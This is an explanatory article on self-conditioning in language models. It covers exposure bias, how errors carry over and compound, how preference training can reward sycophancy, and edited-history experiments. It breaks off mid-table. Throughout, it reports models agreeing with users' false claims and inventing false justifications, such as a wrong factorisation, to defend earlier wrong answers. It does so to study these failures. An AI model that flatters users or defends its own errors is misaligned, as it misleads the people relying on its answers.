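# Self-conditioning in language models and the build-up of agreement errors over a conversation

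## How a chat model reads its own earlier replies

Self-conditioning is the effect of a language model's earlier output on what it writes later. In a chat, that output is the model's earlier replies. Researchers mostly use the term for mistakes, where a wrong answer stays in the text the model works from and may make later answers worse. Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. Together, these raise the question of whether wrongly agreeing with a user once makes a model more likely to do so again later in the conversation.

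The remedy for agreement errors depends on their cause. If the model's earlier agreement leads it to agree again, deleting those replies or opening a new chat should help. But if the user's insistence is the cause, the errors will return in a new chat when the user insists again.

### A conversation is one long text

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model learnt its probabilities in pre-training by predicting the next token across a huge body of text, nearly all of it written by people. In use, the model continues from words it produced itself, and researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

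Developers make a chat model by taking a pre-trained "base" model and training it further, or fine-tuning it, on data laid out as messages. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, stresses that the chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages into a single text, with special markers where each speaker's part begins, and usually adds a final marker to open the assistant's turn. Without that final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers are only a convention, so two chat models built from the same base model may use different ones.

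The model's only record of the conversation is the text sent to it with each request. Writing a reply does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise treats each request for text as independent. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers, but this mainly saves the developer from resending it. The old messages still go back into the model, and OpenAI charges for them as input each time.

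Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, put this in symbols. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the user's messages and r₁, r₂ and so on are the replies, the model draws its next reply from

π(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ), where hₜ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ).

Here π is the model's probability distribution over replies, and z is anything else that software inserts, such as retrieved documents or saved notes about the user. The replies r₁ to rₜ₋₁ are part of h, along with the user's messages. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model, and the history is all the earlier turns that the model receives as input.

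The history a chat model reads does not always include everything it wrote earlier. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the text a model can work from at once to a "working memory", and when a conversation outgrows it, software has to cut or summarise the older turns. A thinking model also writes out hidden reasoning before its reply, and for a long time developers removed that reasoning from later history. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, older Claude models still work that way, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep the reasoning by default. Their history can therefore contain the reasoning behind a wrong agreement as well as the agreement, so a result from a model that drops its reasoning may not hold for one that keeps it.

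Because the history is just input, a researcher can change it. Anthropic's interface accepts assistant messages that Claude never wrote. In an experiment called an edited history, the researcher replaces, removes or corrects the model's earlier replies and holds everything else fixed. A planted answer is one that the researcher inserts as if the model had given it. Retained reasoning makes such edits harder. On the newest Claude models, changing an early message invalidates the reasoning that follows it, and the interface may then reject the request. The researcher would have to leave that reasoning out, which also changes the history.

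### Why training can reward agreement

A base model continues text in all sorts of ways, many of them useless as answers. Instruction tuning narrows this down by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference training comes next. In the standard recipe, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines, people compare two candidate answers to the same query and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that accounts for those choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula,

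P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where r is the score and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Developers then adjust the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

This recipe, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can encourage flattery through the scores, even though flattery isn't an explicit goal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. When a user states a false belief, the model's possible replies can be divided into those that agree and those that correct it. A small training adjustment makes agreement more common if the agreeing replies have the higher average score, and less common if the correcting replies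 do. The size of the change also depends on how undecided the model was beforehand, and is very small if the model almost never agreed with that falsehood.

They then added a user's mistaken view to factual questions and used real reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they generated many replies to those prompts and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number generated. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

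Evidence from three large collections of human comparisons only partly supports the idea that models learn flattery because human raters prefer it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preferred answer in each collection was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, though ties were the most common result. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the results conflicted, with a gap of +23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another.

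The tendency is widespread. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with only a small, statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024.

### What counts as an agreement error

Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreement with factual falsehoods, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal conflict and support for a user's existing political views. A model could do badly on one measure and well on another, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee and colleagues count only inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance.

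An agreement error here means a reply that endorses a user's claim when the claim is false, or when the model would not endorse it if asked neutrally. The second condition covers matters of judgement, such as whether a business plan is good. These may have no settled answer, but a researcher can still compare the model's answers with and without the user's opinion.

The first half is broader than sycophancy. A model that shares the user's misconception will endorse it even without a tendency to please. Shapira and colleagues exclude such cases from their measure as failures of competence. They should be included when studying build-up, because the mistaken endorsement enters the conversation history either way.

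### A running example

Water boils at about 90 °C in a mountain hut at 3,000 metres, because the boiling point falls with air pressure. A user planning to cook there tells a chat model that the thin air makes water boil at a higher temperature, and the model agrees. The user then asks whether to cook pasta for less time than at home, and the model says yes, although pasta needs longer in cooler water. When the user asks what a thermometer would show in the boiling water, the model answers 110 °C.

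Current models would probably correct this user immediately. The example is useful because each turn has a clear correct reply and the two follow-up questions depend on the false claim without repeating it.

Why is the third reply wrong? There are four candidates, and more than one may be at work:

- The user's claim is still in the history. The statement that water boils hotter in the mountains could steer the third reply even if the model had never endorsed it.
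- The user keeps pressing. This does not happen in the conversation as told, but a more insistent user might open each question with a reminder that the water is hotter up there.
- The conversation has grown long. If fifty messages about routes and packing came between the pasta and the thermometer, the model might do worse simply because it had more text to handle.
- The model's own agreement is in the history, along with the pasta advice that followed from it.

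Only the last of these is self-conditioning. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear programming example that doesn't involve agreement. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to switch to another method, t-SNE. When the model's previous reply was in the history, it copied a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. The model wrote the code correctly when that reply was removed.

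To isolate the effect in the mountain hut conversation, a researcher would keep all three of the user's messages word for word, replace the model's first two replies, and ask for the third reply again. A replacement that corrects the boiling point to 90 °C also gives the model the answer to the thermometer question, so any improvement could come from the new information rather than from the missing agreement. A bland acknowledgement avoids this problem but is shorter than the original, so length is again a possible explanation.

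In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance on tasks such as coding and arithmetic, rather than agreement. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", and in a further test repeated the word until it matched the length of the original. The two versions changed performance by almost the same amount, so a shorter history cannot explain the change.

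Another design removes the user's opinion. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked a question such as whether chess is a sport, inserted either Yes or No as the model's reply, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, and it shifted the odds of the second answer across 22 openly downloadable models. The user expressed no view for the model to side with, so this cannot be sycophancy. It shows that a model's own earlier answer can have an effect by itself. The experiment does not measure how large that effect is when the user has also made a false claim.

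In this example, an answer of 110 °C follows from the claim the model accepted at the start, so the error is inherited and perhaps not new. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoid this ambiguity in their study of self-conditioning, where models keep a running total of numbers. They mark each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A conversation about boiling water has no such scoring rule, but one could follow the pasta question with an unrelated false claim, such as one about vitamins. If the model agreed with that claim, it could not have deduced its answer from the first mistake.

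### Carry-over and compounding

Carry-over means that an error at one turn raises the chance of an error at a later turn. The definition is causal. It compares the same conversation with and without the earlier error:

P(third reply wrong | agreement in the history) > P(third reply wrong | agreement taken out).

Records of ordinary conversations show how often a second error follows a first, but not whether the first caused the second. The rate can be high even when earlier replies have no influence, because a model is likely to fail a hard question twice.

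Errors can cluster within conversations even when earlier replies have no effect on later ones. Suppose half of all conversations concern easy topics, on which a model gives a wrong reply 10% of the time, and half concern hard topics, on which it does so 60% of the time. Within each conversation, the replies are independent. Overall, 35% of first replies are wrong. The second reply is wrong in 53% of the conversations that began with an error, but in only 25% of those that began with a correct reply. This gap arises because six out of seven conversations that began with an error are on hard topics.

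When studying agreement errors, a question may be hard because it involves a popular misconception or because the user writes with great confidence. Benchmarks that count how often models give in at each turn also have trouble separating this difficulty from the effect of the model's earlier replies. Asking a conversation's third question alone in a new chat gives some idea of how hard it is, but this also removes the user's claim, so it can't show whether the earlier replies caused the error.

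Compounding is a stronger condition than carry-over because it requires the chance of an error to keep rising as earlier errors accumulate, by more than length, difficulty or user pressure would produce. Suppose a model wrongly agrees 20% of the time with a clean history and 40% of the time after one earlier agreement. If the rate stays at 40% after two or three agreements, there is carry-over but no compounding. If it rises to 55% after two and 65% after three in conversations of equal length, there is both. Sorting can also make records look as if errors compound when they don't. In the invented example, it alone raises the error rate from 35% at first to 53% after one error and 59% after two.

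People often say that errors "compound" even when the risk at each step never changes. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues start from this calculation and then report that, on their running totals, accuracy per turn falls as the task goes on. Length alone could cause such a fall, so they also edited the histories.

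## Training on correct text and generating from one's own

Researchers had reason to expect self-conditioning long before anyone edited a chat model's history. Because of exposure bias, a model may have had little training in continuing from its own mistakes, so one error could lead to another. Since 2015, researchers have debated how often this happens. Nearly all their evidence concerns errors in general, and none of the studies in this section measured agreement with a user.

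### Teacher forcing

The standard training method is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Water boils at 90 °C up here." Given "Water boils at", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, say 60% to "100" and 5% to "90". The text has "90", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and the software adjusts the weights to make "90" more probable after those words. At the next position the model gets "Water boils at 90", even though it gave "100" the highest probability, because its input always comes from the training text and never from its own predictions.

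For a text of T tokens w₁ to w_T, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

and everything to the right of the bar comes from the training text.

In use, nothing supplies the "90". If the software picks "100", the next input is "Water boils at 100", and the model has to continue from there, which this training sentence did not train it to do. Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias in these terms in 2015. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues describe the feared spiral, in which a wrong token makes the text unfamiliar to the model, which makes another wrong token more likely, which makes the text even less familiar.

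The "correct" token here is the one in the training text, whether or not the sentence is true. The web has plenty of false claims about boiling water, often followed by text that relies on them, so a model may well have been trained on errors of that kind. It has rarely been trained on the sort of text that only a language model produces, such as the same sentence repeated ten times.

Exposure bias requires an imperfect model as well as teacher forcing. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that minimising the teacher-forcing loss also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the training text and the text the model would generate. A model that learnt perfectly would write text with the same statistics as its training data, so there would be no mismatch. Every real model is imperfect,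 so the dispute is about how much harm the mismatch does.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied the same problem in machines that learn by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a careful driver who stays in the middle of the lane. The program steers well there, but sooner or later it drifts towards the verge, where it has no examples to copy, and it may then steer even worse.

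Let e be the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any one step, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Ross and Bagnell showed that over T steps the learner can make on the order of eT² mistakes, rather than the roughly eT one might expect.

The square comes from adding up the damage. A first mistake at step t can spoil that step and every later one. If its chance is about e at each step, the expected number of spoilt steps is roughly

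e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2.

One factor of T is the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of steps it can spoil. With an error rate e of 0.1% per step and T = 100, independent mistakes would spoil 0.1 steps on average, while a learner that never recovers would spoil about 4.9. Doubling T to 200 doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second, to 18.8.

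This is the worst case, and it depends on the learner failing to recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth in error to this failure. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the total error falls back to the order of eT under two conditions. The learner must have practised in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, which is the idea behind the paper's training method, DAgger, and the expert must be able to get back on course from those situations within a few steps.

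Arora and colleagues applied the result to language. The text so far corresponds to the road, the next token to the turn of the wheel, and teacher forcing to copying an expert from recordings. The total extra error of a model that writes T tokens is then between eT and eT². For a text of 500 tokens, the upper bound is 500 times the lower bound.

### Independent errors and errors that carry over

At the bottom of the range, errors have no influence on each other. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right in a row with probability pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this round to find the length at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

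t = ln(s)/ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the answer is 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is 693, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times as long.

The formula assumes a constant, independent p, and it also assumes that a single error ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration. They note that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar ones in 2023, in a slide deck with a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But a conversation continues after the first wrong agreement. For agreement errors, the formula would at most give the probability of reaching a certain turn without one. What happens afterwards depends on the error rate after an error, which the formula doesn't include.

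The simplest model that includes it has two states. Suppose a chat model's reply is wrong 2% of the time after a correct reply and 30% of the time after a wrong one. An error makes the next error 15 times likelier, which is strong carry-over. Let x be the long-run share of wrong replies. Then

x = 0.02(1 − x) + 0.30x, which gives x = 0.02/0.72, or about 2.8%.

If a model errs 2% of the time after a correct reply and 30% of the time after a wrong one, its long-run error rate is about 2.8%, barely more than the 2% it would have with no carry-over. The rate stays low because most errors are followed by a correct reply. After a wrong reply, the chance of error is 30% at the next turn, then 10.4%, 4.9% and 3.4%. Compared with a correct reply in the same place, one wrong reply adds about 0.4 further errors over the rest of the conversation.

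The long-run error rate is very sensitive to the recovery rate. If the 30% were 90%, the long-run error rate would be 17%. At 98%, half of all replies would be wrong, and at 100% the model would never recover and every reply would eventually be wrong. The 98% case has the same arithmetic as an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite to show that errors can grow with the square of the length. Errors in that example grow this way at first and then level off at half of all steps.

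In the two-state model, the error rate depends only on the latest reply. A real history contains all the earlier replies, so the rate might depend on how many of them were wrong. Suppose it starts at 2%, rises by 5 percentage points with each earlier error and never comes back down. One error then raises the rate by 5 points, compared with 28 in the two-state model, but by the thirtieth turn the average rate is about 8% and still climbing. Errors compound here, while in the two-state model they carry over to the next turn without compounding. An experiment that plants one wrong answer and checks only the next turn could not distinguish compounding from carry-over alone.

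### The dispute over language models

Most early work treated the problem as serious and tried to remove it. Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own text and training rewards or penalises the result. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, stayed closer to teacher forcing. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) describes the procedure as randomly choosing, at each position, whether to input the true token or one sampled from the model. The token to predict is still the true one. Bengio and colleagues began with true tokens and moved gradually towards mostly generated ones. They reported significant improvements on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image-captioning competition.

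Better captions do not prove that exposure bias was the problem, since a training method can help for other reasons. Arora and colleagues argue that, in general, the researchers who proposed these remedies showed better output but did not show that the improvement came from less exposure bias.

He et al. tested for the bias. If it is serious, they reasoned, a model should write much better after a human-written opening than after one of its own. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chat models, on Wikipedia articles and gave it openings of both kinds, 20 to 60 words long. They then scored the next 20 words on their resemblance to real text and on their variety. Human-written openings improved the scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the opening. Crowd workers also rated the continuations from 0 to 5. Their ratings for the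 two kinds of opening differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality and by about 0.12 for how well the continuation fitted its opening.

When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the opening, one of the resemblance scores fell by roughly 6 to 10%, but the effect faded as the model generated more text. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it may keep ordinary errors from building up.

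Their test has limits, some of which they list themselves. A model that ignored its context would pass. The scores also measured whether the text read like Wikipedia, not whether it was true, which limits what the test can show about agreement errors. "Water boils at a higher temperature up here" is false at altitude but reads like an ordinary sentence, so a model could recover from scrambled words every time and still build on that claim.

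Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion using the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave it 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens and let it continue each text to as many as 512. In place of a human expert, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia, and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged. They then compared the total divergence with eT, the amount expected if errors did not accumulate. The excess was 39% when the model sampled tokens according to its probabilities and 61% when it always took the most likely token. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the text's length, so the total error grew almost with the square of the length.

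They also found that perplexity, the usual test score for language models, misses this. Perplexity is measured on human-written text, and its correlation with the error per token was 0.9997 on such text but only 0.40 on the model's own text.

These results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues mainly studied openings of up to 60 words, with some checks at 80 and 100, so they could have missed a slow build-up over 500 tokens. "Almost with the square" describes the shape of Arora and colleagues' curve more than its size. At 500 tokens their upper bound would allow an excess of nearly 50,000%, so 39% or 61% is very close to the bottom of the range. The excess also depended heavily on how the software picked tokens. It fell to 25% with more random sampling, while always picking the most likely token made GPT-2 loop, for example by repeating one sentence about a naval blockade. Another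 weakness is that the stand-in expert was also trained with teacher forcing, so its predictions on GPT-2's stranger texts may have been poor.

*Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) mentions work by Wang and Sennrich that linked exposure bias to invented content in machine translation, especially when the system translated kinds of text it had not been trained on.

### What researchers have learned since

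*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that teacher forcing need not make errors grow with the square of the sequence's length if two main conditions hold. The learner must use the logarithmic loss, as language models do, and be flexible enough to represent the expert exactly. The log losses at each step add up to the log loss of the whole text, so a learner that does well on this loss is also close to the expert over whole sequences, and its own output cannot stray far. The earlier proof that no method can avoid squared growth applies to learners with separate rules for each step, whereas a language model uses the same weights at every step. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner any worse relative to the expert. The results for generated text were similar but less clear-cut.

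No model can exactly represent everything people have written, though. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that errors accumulate again in this case. Even when a good model is available to the learner, next-token training can produce one whose distance from the target grows with the length of the text. Changing the loss helps only up to a point, because in the worst case the error of any method that sums a loss over tokens grows at least in proportion to length. A different method avoids this in principle but needs too much computation to be practical.

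Errors should therefore accumulate most when a model imitates something beyond its capacity, and recent measurements fit this. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to copy a large "teacher". *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) took a student that handles both images and text, and compared its errors when continuing reference answers with its errors when continuing its own. The gap widened as the answers got longer. Researchers still use Arora and colleagues' measure for such students, for example in *DistillLens* (2026).

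*Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) is the most direct recent test. It examined a model that generates streams of stock-market messages. Over 500 messages, the divergence between the model's output and the real continuation grew to 3.1 times its initial level, while the divergence between real streams stayed flat. Further training on next-message prediction did not slow the build-up, but training with a second model that judged whole sequences cut it by 26%.

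*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error when it analyses how output worsens with length. That assumption suits a task where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. In a conversation, though, a model can correct itself by saying "I was wrong about the boiling point", and the two-state example shows how much the build-up of errors depends on how often it does so.

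Unlike most of the models in these studies, today's chat models have also had some training on their own text, because preference training scores replies they generated. That training may not include conversations in which their own earlier replies were wrong.

### The snowballing study

In 2023 the question moved from odd-sounding text to false statements. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked whether a model makes false claims to support an earlier mistake when it could have recognised those claims as false. They tested GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT built on GPT-3.5, with 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

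- Is a given number prime? The right answer was always yes.
- Was there ever a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? The right answer was always no.
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, is there a route from one city to another? The right answer was again always no.

The models nearly always answered before they explained, with Yes or No as the first token in 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's. The questions take several steps to work out, and a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so this first word was often wrong. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. The models justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

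Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about the false claim in a new session, without the rest of the explanation. For example, when asked whether 9677 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 said no. On average, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flight connections but only 37% of its false factors. It may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the claims it missed.

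Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 still made an error, it could recognise the false step in 95% of cases if shown that step separately. A mistake partway through the reasoning could apparently have the same effect as a wrong first word.

The study shows that many of the false claims did not come from ignorance. It is weaker evidence that the early "No" caused them, which Zhang and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. The follow-up question removed that word, but it was also easier because it was shorter and asked about a single fact. For the false factors and flights, "no" was always the right reply to the follow-up, so a model that tends to answer no would have scored well. A cleaner test would keep the original question, change only the opening word of the answer, and check whether the false factor disappears.

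"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" suggests that snowballing is probably a result of exposure bias, but this explanation fits only loosely. Exposure bias predicts errors when the text becomes unfamiliar, and "No, 9677 is not a prime number" is an ordinary sentence. People who open with an answer usually go on to defend it, so a model that had learnt human writing perfectly might do the same. If so, better imitation of human text would not remove the effect.

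Both models are now long out of date, and a thinking model works through questions like these before answering. The pattern is still relevant to agreement errors. A reply that opens by telling the mountain cook "You're right" has already taken a position, and the explanation that follows has to either fit that position or retract it. However, the study only looked at the effect within a single reply, so it did not test whether it lasts into the next turn.

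### Errors that recur in code

Another result looks like much stronger evidence of one error leading to another. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) took 100,000 Python functions from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave a model called CodeGen everything in the file up to the start of the function and had it write the rest. They then used an automatic checker to find errors in the existing code and in the model's addition. The results below are for the version with 2 billion weights.

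| Type of error | How often the model made it when the existing code had it | Times likelier than when the existing code did not | Share of the model's errors that had a match in the existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name with no definition | 26.3% | 7.8 | 26.0% |
| Variable that the code never uses | 14.1% | 8.5 | 8.6% |
| Text template with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 215.5 | 35.1% |
| Definition replaced before any use | 2.4% | 21.2 | 22.3% |
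| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 108.7 | 1.1% |

The ratios are largest for errors that the model otherwise almost never made. Its rate for empty text templates was about 0.1% when the existing code had none and 21% when it had some, a ratio above 200. Even so, the last column shows that most errors of every type appeared where the existing code had no such error.

Ding and colleagues suggest that the model was continuing a pattern in its input. They may well be right, but these figures are correlations, and files with errors may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the programmer's habits. The study's design may also have produced some of the matches. Ding and colleagues discarded the part of each file after the function, so a helper function defined further down would count as an undefined name in both the existing code and the completion. Such a file would show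 the "error" twice without one having caused the other.

People also wrote the existing code, so even a proven effect would come from errors in the input rather than the model's own errors.

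## What happens when past answers are edited to be wrong

The figures on code completion could not show that one error caused another. Researchers can test this by writing errors into a model's input. Three groups did so in 2025 and 2026, and all found that wrong answers in the input led to more wrong answers. Their results seem to conflict on whether thinking models are affected. The accuracy figures below concern errors in general, not agreement with a user.

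### Separating earlier errors from length and difficulty

A model may do worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the questions have become harder, because it has more text to handle, or because it has made mistakes along the way. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested older models such as GPT-4o-mini in 100-turn conversations where they kept track of things like a budget or a warehouse's stock. Şenol set the difficulty for each model and kept it constant, so harder questions cannot explain why accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within twenty turns. By then, however, the history contained both more text and more wrong answers, and either could be the cause.

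An edited history separates these two. The researcher writes 99 replies in the model's usual format, once with every answer right and once with some of them wrong, and has the model answer the same hundredth question after each version. If the questions at turn 1 and turn 100 are equally hard, two subtractions give the two effects:

effect of length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after correct replies

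effect of errors = accuracy at turn 100 after correct replies − accuracy at turn 100 after partly wrong replies

Suppose a model is right 98% of the time at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 when its earlier replies are correct, and 70% at turn 100 when some of those replies have been edited to be wrong. Length then lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the errors lower it by another 20. The researcher also chooses where to put the errors, so they aren't concentrated in the conversations with the hardest questions, as natural errors are.

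The method has its own weaknesses. A planted error may be one the model would never make, and the model might react to its strangeness. The result is also an average, which can hide a lot of variation. For example, when Li and colleagues neutralised single earlier replies, later performance improved in some cases and got worse or stayed the same in others.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that its difficulty could not explain a model's failures. They gave the model a dictionary that matched 100 common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total only.

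For example, if "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the first two totals are 88 and 57. Suppose the model replies 60 instead of 57, and the next word is "could", which is 25. The true total is 82, but the scoring counts 85 as correct because it is the model's previous answer plus 25. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model updates its previous answer correctly. A wrong total doesn't make the next turn any harder, since adding 25 to 60 is as easy as adding it to 57.

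The first runs, done without any editing, used Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two families of openly downloadable models, in sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion weights. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

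To find out why accuracy falls over a conversation, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with totals of their own and varied the share that were wrong. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so the length of the conversation accounted for some of the drop. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They plot these results as curves without stating the values, so the size of the effect can only be estimated.

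The largest models had mostly overcome the decline caused by length, but not the decline caused by errors in their history. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, all running without thinking, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a fully correct history. Their accuracy still dropped as the share of planted errors rose.

The errors at turn 100 were probably ordinary slips, which the models made more often when their history was full of slips. A model that corrected the total, returning to the true 82 in the example, would also count as wrong, but the non-thinking models are unlikely to have done this. Working out the true total at turn 100 means adding 100 numbers, and even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed when they had to add more than six in one turn.

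Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in less artificial tasks. They reviewed by hand other researchers' annotations of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% for ALFWorld, a simulated household. These are judgements about natural failures, so they show that the pattern occurs but not that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

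### Why the thinking models held steady

With thinking turned on, the planted errors no longer affected the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier totals were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct results may weaken thinking models' tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Another possibility is that the later history left out the models' earlier reasoning, so they reasoned afresh at each turn. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

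The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the Qwen3 thinking models had the training and also had their earlier reasoning removed from the history. A test on Gemma 3 doesn't settle the question, because Gemma had neither. Sinha and colleagues told Gemma to reason step by step and kept that reasoning in its history, with errors written into it, and its accuracy still fell. They kept the reasoning because Gemma stopped reasoning when its history had no earlier examples. If removing the reasoning protected Qwen3, recent Claude models may not have the same protection, because they keep their earlier reasoning.

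It is also unclear how completely the thinking models ignored their earlier replies. They could have worked out the true total from the user's messages, which contained every word, but they would then have been marked wrong whenever the previous total was wrong. Since their scores stayed high, they probably used the latest total and ignored the older ones.

If so, they did the task as intended but also carried the wrong total forward. In the mountain hut example, this would mean accepting that water boils hotter at altitude and reasoning carefully from there to 110 °C. The scoring is designed to leave out such inherited errors.

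Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured inheritance directly, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking off. The model kept a ledger in which every line began with a count of the records so far. It never got this count wrong in 8,000 unedited steps. Serval then edited one of the model's own lines, at around step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected itself. Sinha and colleagues' rule would score all the later steps as correct, although every count was wrong.

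### Wrong drafts of the answer itself

A wrong total from turn 40 doesn't suggest any particular answer at turn 100. But in practice, the earlier mistake is often an answer to the same question the model is working on, as when a user asks it to improve a failed attempt. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 11 reasoning models on 8 tasks, including four mathematics competitions, science and general-knowledge questions, a test of code reasoning and a number puzzle.

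For each task, they took the three openly downloadable models that did best on it, which they called anchor models. They kept only the problems for which these anchors gave at least two right and two wrong answers, and used the wrong answers as drafts. Each tested model then solved every problem 16 times each with no draft, one wrong draft and two wrong drafts. The drafts contained the written solution but not the hidden reasoning behind it. They prompted the model to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write its own solution.

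One or two wrong drafts usually lowered scores on the mathematics competitions by 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the results for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), including a version in which the model was told in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
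| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | not tested |
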